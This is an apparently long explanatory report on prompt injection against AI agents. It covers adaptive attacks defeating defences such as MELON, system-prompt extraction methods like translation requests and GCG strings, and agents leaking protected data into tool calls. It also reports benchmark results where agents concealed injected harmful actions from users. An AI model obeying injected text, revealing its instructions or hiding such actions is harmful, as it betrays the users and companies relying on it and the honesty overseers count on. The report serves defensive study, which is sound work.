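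*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of context, details of the agent's tools. It ran two fixed injections from AgentDojo on the same 882 cases. The first was the important message with names, and the second added details of the tools needed for the attacker's goal. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was tested only on the banking and chat tasks, because elsewhere the model could not carry out the attacker's tasks even when the user asked for them directly.

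| What the attack text adds | Agent's model | Without it (%) | With it (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both names, general tasks | GPT-4o | 45.8 | 47.7 | +1.9 |
| Both names, banking data theft | GPT-4o | 12.7 | 16.8 | +4.1 |
| Tool details | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0 | 32.9 | −0.1 |
| Tool details | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1 | 18.8 | −3.3 |
| Tool details | Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 17.1 | +6.2 |

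These comparisons are fair in one respect, because each attack text was fixed and neither side could search for a better one. They show that names and tool details add little to a stock injection. A likely reason is that the model already has the specifications of its tools, so an attacker can describe the goal in plain words and let the model choose the tool and fill in the arguments. The details helped most in attacks on the smallest model, which fits this explanation, though one result is weak support. The tests provide little evidence about an attacker who uses knowledge of the tools to choose a different route to the goal, as the contract thief did.

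In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, trying several wordings helped more than knowing the names. When they counted an attack as successful if any of four stock injections worked on a case, the success rate was about 10 points higher than with the important message alone. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same procedure in the banking tests and found a gain of 2.5 points, somewhat less than the gain from knowing the names.

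### Knowing the defence

Knowledge of a defence might matter more, since an attacker can aim at its particular weakness. MELON is a good example because its method is simple to state. *MELON* (2025) starts from the observation that a hijacked agent has stopped working on its user's request. Write T for the request, A for the agent's earlier actions and O for everything its tools have returned. Once an injection in O has taken over, the agent's next action depends almost entirely on O:

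P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O).

In normal work, the request still matters, and the two probabilities differ. MELON tests for this at each step.

1. The software runs the model as usual, with the request and the history.
2. It also runs the model on the tool outputs alone, with a neutral task in place of the user's request. The neutral task is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
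3. It stores every tool call that the second run proposes, because an injected action may show up there several steps before the normal run gets to it.
4. It turns each call from the normal run into a short description and compares it with the stored ones. If a numerical measure of similarity between any two exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent.

The original evaluation used four general injection texts that did not take MELON into account. He and colleagues also found that fixed texts almost never got past MELON when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, although up to 15 percent did when it used Llama 3.3 70B.

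He and colleagues then compared two kinds of attacker. Their "realistic" attacker does not know how the agent works, which defence protects it or what the user has asked for, and cannot watch it run, so must write texts that work across many systems. Their "adaptive" attacker knows all of these things and sees the agent's inputs and outputs, including the defence's reactions. A language model played the adaptive attacker. It received a description of the defence and a summary of the calls the defence had blocked, and kept revising its most promising texts.

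They ran this attacker on 61 AgentDojo cases, first with 200 attempts per case and then with 500. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attacker succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard is a trained classifier that looks for injections, and PromptArmor asks a language model to remove them. AttriGuard, their own defence, reruns each decision with the retrieved text made less like an instruction, and blocks any tool call the agent no longer makes.

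| Defence | Fixed texts | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| PromptArmor | 0.0 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| MELON | 0.0 | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| AttriGuard | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The jump from 0 to 82 percent against MELON is not an estimate of V, because between the first two columns the attacker gains a description of the defence, the user's task, live feedback and up to 200 attempts. Only the number of attempts changes between the last two columns, and this adds at most 8 points. Half of the successes against MELON within the first budget took no more than about ten attempts, but each of those attempts drew on feedback that a stranger sending an email would not get.

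Running the same search with and without telling the attacker how the defence works would isolate the effect of that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues reported such a comparison for MELON, in which attackers succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowing the method and 95 percent of the time when they knew it. If the two searches had equal budgets, knowing the method added 19 points out of a possible 24. The informed attacker could write instructions that did not apply when MELON ran the agent a second time, but most of the success did not depend on that trick, since search alone already defeated MELON in most cases.

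Knowledge of AttriGuard helped attackers much less. Some of the attacking model's texts drew on this knowledge by asking the rewriting step to leave the passage unchanged, but those attempts failed. In every successful case, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a certain website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. A mild hint that more information was available there was enough. The 6.6 percent success rate is 4 cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 percent.

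The broadest comparison is in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. The attacker always tried to make the agent write the user's passport number into a calendar event that the attacker could read.

- In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes an injection, and a second suggests improvements on the basis of the probability that the target would comply.
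- Beam search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only the target's finished output and prefers texts whose output comes closest to the desired tool call.

Shi and colleagues ran each attack twice. The first time, they used the attack to develop texts on the undefended model, then tried those texts on the defended one. The second time, they developed the texts with the defence in place. The attacks used no description of any defence, so the added knowledge came from access to a working copy of the protected agent. Each cell gives the best text's success rate in percent, first without that access and then with it.

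| Defence | Actor-critic | Beam search | TAP | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 | 67.6 → 98.4 |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 | 75.2 → 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing retrieved text | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 | 77.4 → 95.2 |
| Warning after retrieved text | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 10.8 | 5.8 → 10.8 |
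| Filter for improbable text | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 | 99.8 → 75.0 |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 | 44.2 → 66.2 |
| Second model compares response with retrieved text | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 | 68.2 → 14.8 |
| Second model compares response with user's request | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 | 0.4 → 3.0 |

Access to the defence helped the actor-critic attack on Spotlighting most, raising its success rate from 18.0 to 82.4 percent. Extra effort does not explain the gain, since the attack needed about 31,700 queries to find its best text without access and about 3,600 with it. But the 64-point gain overstates V, because S is the success rate of the best attack available, and an attacker without access could use TAP, whose texts succeeded 75.2 percent of the time. The last column therefore comes closest to V,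 and it shows a gain of only 7 points against Spotlighting.

In 8 of the 24 pairs, the attack did worse with access than without it. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences return a noisy signal that misleads the search, while the agent is still vulnerable to a good attack. The clearest case is the second model that compares responses with retrieved text. Attacks developed against it succeeded at most 14.8 percent of the time, but an attack text developed elsewhere succeeded 68.2 percent of the time. A developer who tested this defence only with adaptive attacks would have thought it much stronger than it was.

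If an attacker with access can use whichever text works better, the gain ranges from 0 to 31 points across the eight defences and averages about 11. Some of that gain comes from extra effort rather than access, because this attacker has the results of both searches. But Shi and colleagues chose each attack's best text by its success against the defended model, which also helped the attacker without access and so lowers the estimate.

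### Repeated attempts in place of knowledge

Attackers who never see an agent's private instructions or data can still succeed often if they can make enough attempts. Shi and colleagues developed their injections on invented conversations and tested them on other conversations with different passport numbers. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three attacks succeeded in more than 70 percent of test conversations in every setting they tried. The TAP attack usually needed at most a few thousand queries, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

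Shi and colleagues used a crude search to improve a blunt demand for the passport number, which initially worked in 4 percent of held-out conversations. They randomly dropped vowels and changed capital letters for 100 rounds, keeping the best version each time, and the success rate rose to 32 percent. The search relied only on how often each version worked, not on any insight into the agent.

That count is itself information that a stranger who emails the office assistant may not be able to get. But he can rent the same model, write a system prompt like one the company might use, and refine his text on that setup before sending any email. How well this would work depends on whether text tuned on guessed instructions still succeeds with the real ones. The Gemini experiments don't show whether it does, because they used the same system prompt in development and testing.

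Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons on a model released in 2026. In the nearest results, from Gong and colleagues, stock injections with unrelated goals rarely succeeded against seven recent models, whereas in AgentDojo the important message succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of cases. The tests differ, but if the lower rates hold, an uninformed attacker with a stock text now has a much lower S(K0, B), and knowledge could raise it by more.

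## How do attackers learn an agent's instructions, and can secrecy protect them?

Most of the comparisons of informed and uninformed attackers gave the informed ones their knowledge. A real attacker has to find it, and a company gains little by hiding its agent's instructions if he can find them easily. The man who wants the contract needs to learn that an open invoice number unlocks the supplier record. He might read the rule somewhere, get the assistant to repeat it, or infer it from what the assistant refuses to do. He might also ask a supplier, because the company has to explain the rule to any supplier that moves offices.

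### Instructions that anyone can read

Some developers publish their instructions. Anthropic began publishing the main system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI also publishes the source code of its coding agent, Codex CLI, including the agent's instructions. These texts cover the two companies' own products, but a business that builds an agent on one of their models writes its own system prompt and can keep it private.

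Even a private agent often contains public parts. Open-source agent software comes with default prompts, tool definitions and checks, which an attacker can read. Many coding agents take standing instructions from a file in the project's code repository, so anyone can read those instructions if the repository is public. Tool makers also publish their tools' names and arguments in documentation that attackers can read.

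Private instructions also leak. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites public GitHub collections of system prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. Outsiders extracted these prompts, which include details of how each product's tools are connected. An attacker who targets one of these products can start by looking up its prompt.

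Some leaks come from the software around the model, so training the model to guard its prompt would not prevent them. *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (OSV, 2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one such leak in a web interface for language models. In version 0.6.40, when an ordinary user's browser requested the list of available models, the server's reply included the system prompts that an administrator had set.

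### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

Prompt extraction means getting a system to reveal its system prompt or the information in it. In an early case from February 2023, a student named Kevin Liu used ordinary sentences to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its instructions within days of its launch.

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, did it by computation. They attacked LLaMA-2-7b-chat, whose weights are public, and used GCG, the gradient search described earlier, to look for a string x that solves

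x* = argmin over x in X of E[ L(c_S ⊕ x ⊕ c_E ⊕ t) ].

Here c_S is the text before the attack, including the system prompt, c_E is the text after it, and t is the output the attacker wants. The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text, X is the set of strings the attacker allows, and the loss L is small when the model is likely to produce t. For extraction, t is a copy of the system prompt. The search averages the loss over many contexts, so the string it finds does not depend on any particular prompt. Geiping and colleagues found a string of non-alphabetic symbols that made the model repeat system prompts it had instructions to hide. The attacker needed the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the prompt.

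Serpa and colleagues cite two studies that tested finished applications. Liu and colleagues attacked 36 commercial AI applications and found 31 vulnerable, in some cases to theft of the system prompt. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) studied 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, and found 92.2 percent vulnerable to prompt extraction. That figure covers a single company's platform, and a custom GPT's author has few ways to add protection outside the model.

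Serpa and colleagues tested many more models in a study they call Nevan. They took 363 from OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through one interface, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and instructions never to reveal it, even in translation or in a game, and not to confirm or deny guesses about it. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then tried to get the code, with a researcher guiding it for most of the campaign. An attack succeeded if the exact code appeared in a reply.

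The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82 percent. Another 17 were unavailable or did not work with text prompts. Excluding those, the agent succeeded with 86 percent. After getting the code from a model, it moved on to the others.

| Stage | What the agent tried | Models that revealed the code | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared methods | Requests to translate, simplify, label or repeat the instructions | 234 | 112 |
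| Methods from the literature | A false compliance audit, and a series of small agreements | 2 | 110 |
| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | More languages, adaptation for a foreign market, changes of layout | 59 | 51 |
| Researcher choosing the direction | Many further methods, aimed mainly at the hardest models | 1 | 50 |

Most successful attacks took a single message. Asking for a French translation worked on 116 models, even though the system prompt explicitly prohibited translation. French was the first language the agent tried, so this result does not show that French works better than other languages.

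The 82 percent is the share of models on which the agent succeeded when it could try repeatedly, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It also counts a little-used role-playing model the same as a popular one. The newest models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all kept the code, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 revealed it. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 revealed the code and GPT-5 did not.

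The last stage involved about 2,700 conversations with 68 models, or roughly 40 each, and succeeded against only one more model. If 40 independent attempts on a model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7 percent per attempt, because at that rate all 40 would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). A patient attacker would then have a good chance of succeeding. The attempts were not independent, however, and Serpa and colleagues treat a failed attack only as evidence that their methods failed.

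A model that keeps a code secret may still be easy to mislead about its task. GPT-5.6 Sol never revealed the code during the Nevan campaign, but it often accepted incorrect changes to its task in Gong and colleagues' near-target tests.

Nevan's test for success is also stricter than necessary for an attacker who wants to learn rules. Such an attacker needs only the meaning of a rule, whereas a code is useless unless every character is correct. If the office assistant refused to quote its system prompt but explained that it can change an address only for someone who quotes an open invoice, the contract thief would still learn all he needed. Serpa and colleagues did not test how often models reveal the meaning of their instructions without quoting them.

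### Checking that an extracted prompt is genuine

A model asked for its system prompt may invent a convincing one. Researchers who wrote the prompt can compare the output with the original. Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each attack string and measured how much of the target text appeared in them. Serpa and colleagues instead planted a random code of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt. There are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible codes, so a model could not produce the right one by luck. A reply containing the code proves that something leaked from the system prompt, but not that the rest of the reply is accurate.

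People outside a company can't compare an extracted prompt with the original, but they can check it by extracting it again in a new conversation, using a different method. Invented text tends to vary, so two long passages that match word for word probably have a common source. Outsiders checked the Bing Chat instructions this way when Marvin von Hagen, another student, obtained matching text by posing as a developer. Microsoft later confirmed that the instructions were real.

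Matching copies can still be incomplete, and a company could plant a false prompt that would come out the same every time. A further check is to find an unusual rule in the extracted text and test whether the product follows it. For an attacker, this is the most important check, because a rule the agent follows is useful even if its wording is slightly wrong, whereas relying on an outdated rule would waste an attempt.

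### Leaks through tool calls

All these extraction methods require the attacker to see what the model writes. A stranger who emails the office assistant sees nothing unless the assistant replies or sends him a file. Instructions can also leak through tool calls. In the Nevan study, three models revealed the code when the agent asked them to save their instructions to a file. A supplier already in the office assistant's record could try asking for a delivery schedule with the handling rules attached.

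Dong and colleagues studied how private information gets into tool calls, using invented personal profiles rather than system prompts. The agent had to prepare a product offer and could see a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but it was not allowed to pass them on. The tool had fields where these details would fit. In most sessions, a memo that an attacker could have written pressed for the details, and some versions claimed that the launch could not go ahead without them. The researchers tested every combination of six levels of pressure and four versions of the privacy rule once on each of five models.

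The agents copied protected details into 60 of the 120 tool calls. Those calls included more than three of the four details on average. With no visible rule, 20 of 30 calls contained protected details. The number fell to 18 with a general request to share as little as possible, 14 with a ban on the four fields, and 8 with a ban that explicitly took priority over memos. Under this strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

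These numbers come from a small test in which each model faced each version of the rule only six times. The newest Claude model tested was Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Dong and colleagues also put the rule, the profile and the memo into one labelled block of text, which gave the models less help in telling them apart than a well-built agent would. Nothing left the test machine. The result is still relevant to system prompts, because an instruction to keep them private is another rule the model has to apply itself.

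A person watching the conversation might miss such a leak. The two DeepSeek models accounted for 26 of the 60 leaks, and the text around their tool calls never mentioned a prohibition or an exception to one. To catch leaks, a company therefore has to inspect the values in each tool call.

### Inferring rules from refusals

An attacker can also learn a rule by observing how the agent behaves. A supplier can write to the office assistant twice, once with an open invoice number and once without. If only one request changes the address, he has found the rule. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the software security organisation's list of risks, states that attackers who use an application "will almost certainly" be able to work out many of its restrictions, even without seeing the exact wording of its instructions.

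Refusals can reveal even a random code if the model responds differently to right and wrong guesses. If its responses showed whether each guessed character was correct, an attacker would need at most 62 guesses for each position, or 992 in all, instead of searching through 5 × 10²⁸ codes. Serpa and colleagues tried to exploit differences between refusals and report a behaviour in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro that could allow this kind of attack. They did not count it as a success because the model never produced the whole code.

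Error messages can be more explicit than refusals, because developers write them to help people fix a failed request. The contract thief would learn exactly what to look for from an error such as "no open invoice with this number". The company could replace it with a vague one, but then an honest supplier who mistyped the number would not know what went wrong.

Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues that attackers often begin by finding out what tools and permissions an application has and what it refuses to do. He reports that his team at Akamai, a security company, examined more than 170 AI assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data but still describe its tools and limits. He doesn't say how many did this. When he wrote, Akamai was about to sell a detector for this kind of probing.

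### What secrecy is worth

If attackers have to probe an agent to learn its rules, the company has a chance to notice them. This is the best argument for secrecy, and simple arithmetic shows when it works. Suppose the attacker needs n probes to learn a rule and the company notices each one with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that he learns the rule unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

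An attacker who needs 20 probes to learn a company's secret rule, each with a 5 percent chance of detection, goes unnoticed 36 percent of the time. If the company had published the rule, he would need no probes, and the company would have no chance to detect him before the attack itself. Secrecy also stops attackers who would give up after a few failures. In some cases, the measured gains from knowing an agent's rules or defences are large enough for this protection to matter.

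The calculation depends on two conditions that may not hold. The first is that someone is watching for probes. If no one is, d is zero and the attacker can probe indefinitely. The second is that the attacker must probe the company's own agent. If he can find the prompt in a public collection, hear the rule from a supplier or test a copy of the same product under his own account, the company sees no probes. An attacker who extracts the prompt can also post it, so one successful extraction can expose it to everyone. A company that sells the same agent to thousands of customers therefore gets less from secrecy than one that runs a single agent for its own staff.

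OWASP says that no protection should depend on the system prompt staying secret. According to its 2025 entry, the real risk comes from what developers wrongly entrust to the model, such as a password in the prompt or a decision about who may do what, rather than from disclosure of the prompt itself. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's system prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, which an attacker could learn and then get around. This works only if the bank relies on the chatbot, rather than its payment system, to enforce the limit.

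In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list that replaced the old entry with a broader one. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti, the entry now covers everything the model reads that the user does not see, including tool specifications and retrieved policy documents. Invicti also reports that OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and tells developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this material.

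A company can still keep its prompt private. OWASP's 2025 entry describes internal rules as something to keep confidential, and it advises developers to keep roles and permissions out of the prompt. However, an agent needs some of its rules to do its job, and attackers can extract those. If the office assistant's prompt omitted the invoice rule, the software would still block forbidden changes, but the assistant would keep attempting them and could not tell an honest supplier what was missing.

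The case for publishing an agent's instructions is that outsiders find faults the developer missed. A supplier who read the office assistant's two rules might point out that many people handle invoices, before a thief took advantage of that fact. Because the code of three toolkits is public, Mellafe Zuvic could show that they fail to check the values in tool calls. Publication can also reveal tampering with a prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising South African politics in unrelated conversations after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. The company responded by putting Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review later changes.

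Users have their own interest in knowing an agent's rules, because those rules can affect them. An agent might decline to show a customer some products, for example, or treat certain requests as suspicious. If the rules are secret, attackers can still probe for them, but honest users stay unaware of them for as long as they trust the agent.

Whether publishing the prompt makes an agent safer depends on who reads it and whether the company acts on what they report. A popular product's prompt would have many outside readers and will probably leak anyway, so its company has little to lose by publishing it. Few outsiders would study the office assistant's rules for free, so its company might reasonably show the rules to a hired tester but keep them off its website. In both cases, the company should first assume that the attacker has the prompt and fix whatever he could exploit, so that secrecy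 can delay him but isn't needed to stop him.

### Secret rules and secret keys

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on a secret key that can be replaced. The office assistant's invoice rule cannot serve as that key, because suppliers have to know the rule to comply with it. If it became dangerous, the company would have to design a new rule, change the software and tell every supplier, so the new rule would be public as soon as it was in use.

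A random marker is much closer to a real key. For each request, the software could generate a new 16-character code, place it around the trusted instructions, and tell the model to follow only text marked with it. The attacker writes his email before the code exists, so he cannot copy it. Even if a code leaks, the next request uses a different one, and users don't have to learn anything new.

The code has to expire quickly, because the model can read it and may reveal it. Nevan's target was this sort of string, and 296 models revealed it. Suppose an agent keeps one code for a long task and visits an attacker's website twice. Text on the first page could make the agent include the code in the next address it requests, and the second page could then include the code in its own text. Changing the code at every step would prevent this, provided the software also relabels the trusted text each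 time.

Even a code that never leaks may not protect the agent. Let g be the chance that the attacker has the right code, p₁ the chance that the model follows his text when it carries the code, and p₀ the chance that the model follows it when it does not. His success rate is then

g × p₁ + (1 − g) × p₀.

A fresh secret code brings g close to zero, so the attacker's chance of success is about p₀. In a password system, p₀ is zero because a program compares the password with the stored one and rejects anything else. A language model instead relies on an instruction about the code, which it may not apply to an email that looks like part of its task. An attacker who imitates the style of the agent's trusted text, as Ye and colleagues did, may succeed without the code. DataSentinel, a detector that relies on a hidden key, also depends on how a model responds to the attacker's text. If the model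 obeys 20 percent of the attacker's emails that lack the code, making the code longer or changing it more often won't reduce the attack's success rate below 20 percent.

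## How often do prompt injections succeed against agents in tests?

Most prompt injection tests are meant to measure how often models follow instructions they should ignore. Published results range from 0 to 100 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the tests are designed.

### The parts of a test

AgentDojo, the 2024 collection of simulated work, set a pattern that many later tests follow. Each case has four parts, which for the office assistant might look like this:

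1. The user task: an employee asks the assistant to send a supplier the delivery schedule that came in that morning.
2. The injected task: the attacker wants his own address in the supplier record.
3. The place for the injected text: the body of an email that the assistant has to read to find the schedule.
4. The check: a short program looks at the supplier record after the run and reports whether the attacker's address is there.

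The program checks the final state of the simulated world rather than relying on the agent's answer, because an agent can claim to have taken an action it never took or fail to mention one it did take.

AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every injected task in that setting, so 16 banking requests and 9 attacker goals make 144 cases. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used a version with 949 cases, 560 of them in the office setting. A model's overall attack success rate on that version therefore depends mostly on how it handles office tasks.

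A second program checks whether the agent finished the user's task. AgentDojo reports utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished that task without also carrying out the attacker's. Without this measure, an agent that stopped working whenever it read a suspicious sentence would look perfectly secure, even though any stranger could halt its work by sending it an email. A model too weak to carry out the injected task would also look secure.

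AgentDojo's stock injections rarely work on recent models, as Gong and colleagues' comparison showed. To tell those models apart, testers need better attacks.

### The public competition of 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offered $40,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks on AI agents. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their makers have since replaced both models.

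Participants could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for, but they did not see the full tool definitions or the models' names. After each attempt they saw the agent's response, and they could revise the text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2 percent of all attempts, or 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. The published rates use attempts.

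Gray Swan asked the models' providers to switch off any filters they normally run around the model. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode. The tested models therefore had less protection than many products have.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed only 24 percent of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts. These rates of harmful action, which are higher than the success rates, are more relevant to a company that fears losing a file whether or not anyone notices.

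Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attempts succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against agents that called tools, 3.1 percent against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5 percent against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real sessions, were more like the examples in the models' safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios may overstate the danger.

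They call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, since real attackers usually know less. That is reasonable for a typical attacker unfamiliar with the agent, but the rates average over clumsy attempts as well as good ones, so they don't bound S(K, B), the success rate of the best attack that someone with given knowledge and budget can find. OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's scenarios and ran GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants. Some of the gap may come from extra tries, which are easy for an automated attacker to make.

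### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who doesn't know which model runs an agent may have to use text written for a different model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B.

The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker unsure which model to practise on would therefore do best to choose the most resistant one available. The few participants who succeeded against Opus 4.5 were probably also the best at writing attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

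One attack template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. An attacker using it would need to know what action they want the agent to take, but little about the model.

### Successes that the user cannot see

Most tests count an attack as successful whether or not the user could have noticed it. Lee and colleagues split the attack success rate into two parts:

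attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agent's final answer after each successful injection and label the success overt or covert. An overt success is visible in the answer, for example as a payment to an account the user never mentioned, and a covert one is not.

Lee and colleagues then looked at what the agent did after carrying out the injected task in 2,087 successful attacks on four models in AgentDojo. In about 71 percent of the overt cases, it went straight to its final answer, while in about 68 percent of the covert cases, it returned to the user's request first. Their explanation is that an agent's final answer tends to describe whatever it did last, so the answer can omit the injected action without any intention to deceive.

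Suppose the office assistant changes a supplier's address halfway through the morning's mail, then processes and summarises the remaining messages. The employee reads an accurate summary and has no reason to check the supplier record. The change may still appear in the assistant's log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are usually too long and complex for people to inspect. If the attack succeeds overtly, the employee has a chance to restore the old address before anyone sends the contract.

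### From one attempt to many

A rate of 0.5 percent sounds safe until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 percent, eleven attempts give about the same chance.

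Some scenarios are much harder than others, so real attempts are not independent. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, about 324 per scenario. (The published rates exclude four other scenarios from a trial round.) If every attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance, participants should have succeeded at least once in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, or 80 percent, but they succeeded in 13. Participants chose their own scenarios, so uneven effort explains some of the shortfall.

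The same thing happens whenever p varies between scenarios. Write E for the average over scenarios. Then

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ,

because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p. The left side is the true average chance of at least one success, and the right side is what someone gets by putting the average rate into the formula for independent attempts.

Another Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 shows how large the error can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7 percent success rate would have risen to 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within a hundred. A simple mixture of scenarios fits much better. If each attempt had a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of the scenarios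 and no chance in the rest, the figures would be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them include a large group of scenarios in which a hundred attempts seldom succeed.

Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. For some models they grew faster at times, when attackers may have found a good template. A stranger who emails the office assistant and gets no reply learns far less from each failure.

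He also risks discovery. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that he succeeds before that happens, however patient he is, is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 0.5 percent and d at 5 percent, the attacker succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Without any detection, he would eventually succeed. When p is low, even a modest chance of noticing failures therefore greatly reduces his chance of success, provided the company can recognise him when he returns under another name.

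An attacker can send one email to each of 200 companies, so that no company sees a series of failures. If the companies all run the same agent, an email that fails at the first will probably fail at most of the others, but one that works may work at many. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again.

### Results for current models

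Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. Resisting prompt injection differs from refusing a user's harmful requests, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, which ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

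OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests. The first used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions in early 2026. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5 percent of scenarios on average, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second test used GPT-Red as the attacker. Its indirect injections succeeded against Astra in 0.21 percent of queries, down from 3.77 percent. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, which makes this the easier of the two tests for the model.

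Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent are hard to compare directly, even though both come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both companies' results, at 20.0 percent in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's. Different selections of attacks or different model settings could explain the gap. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's comparison, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra, but only if the ratios would hold on a common set of attacks.

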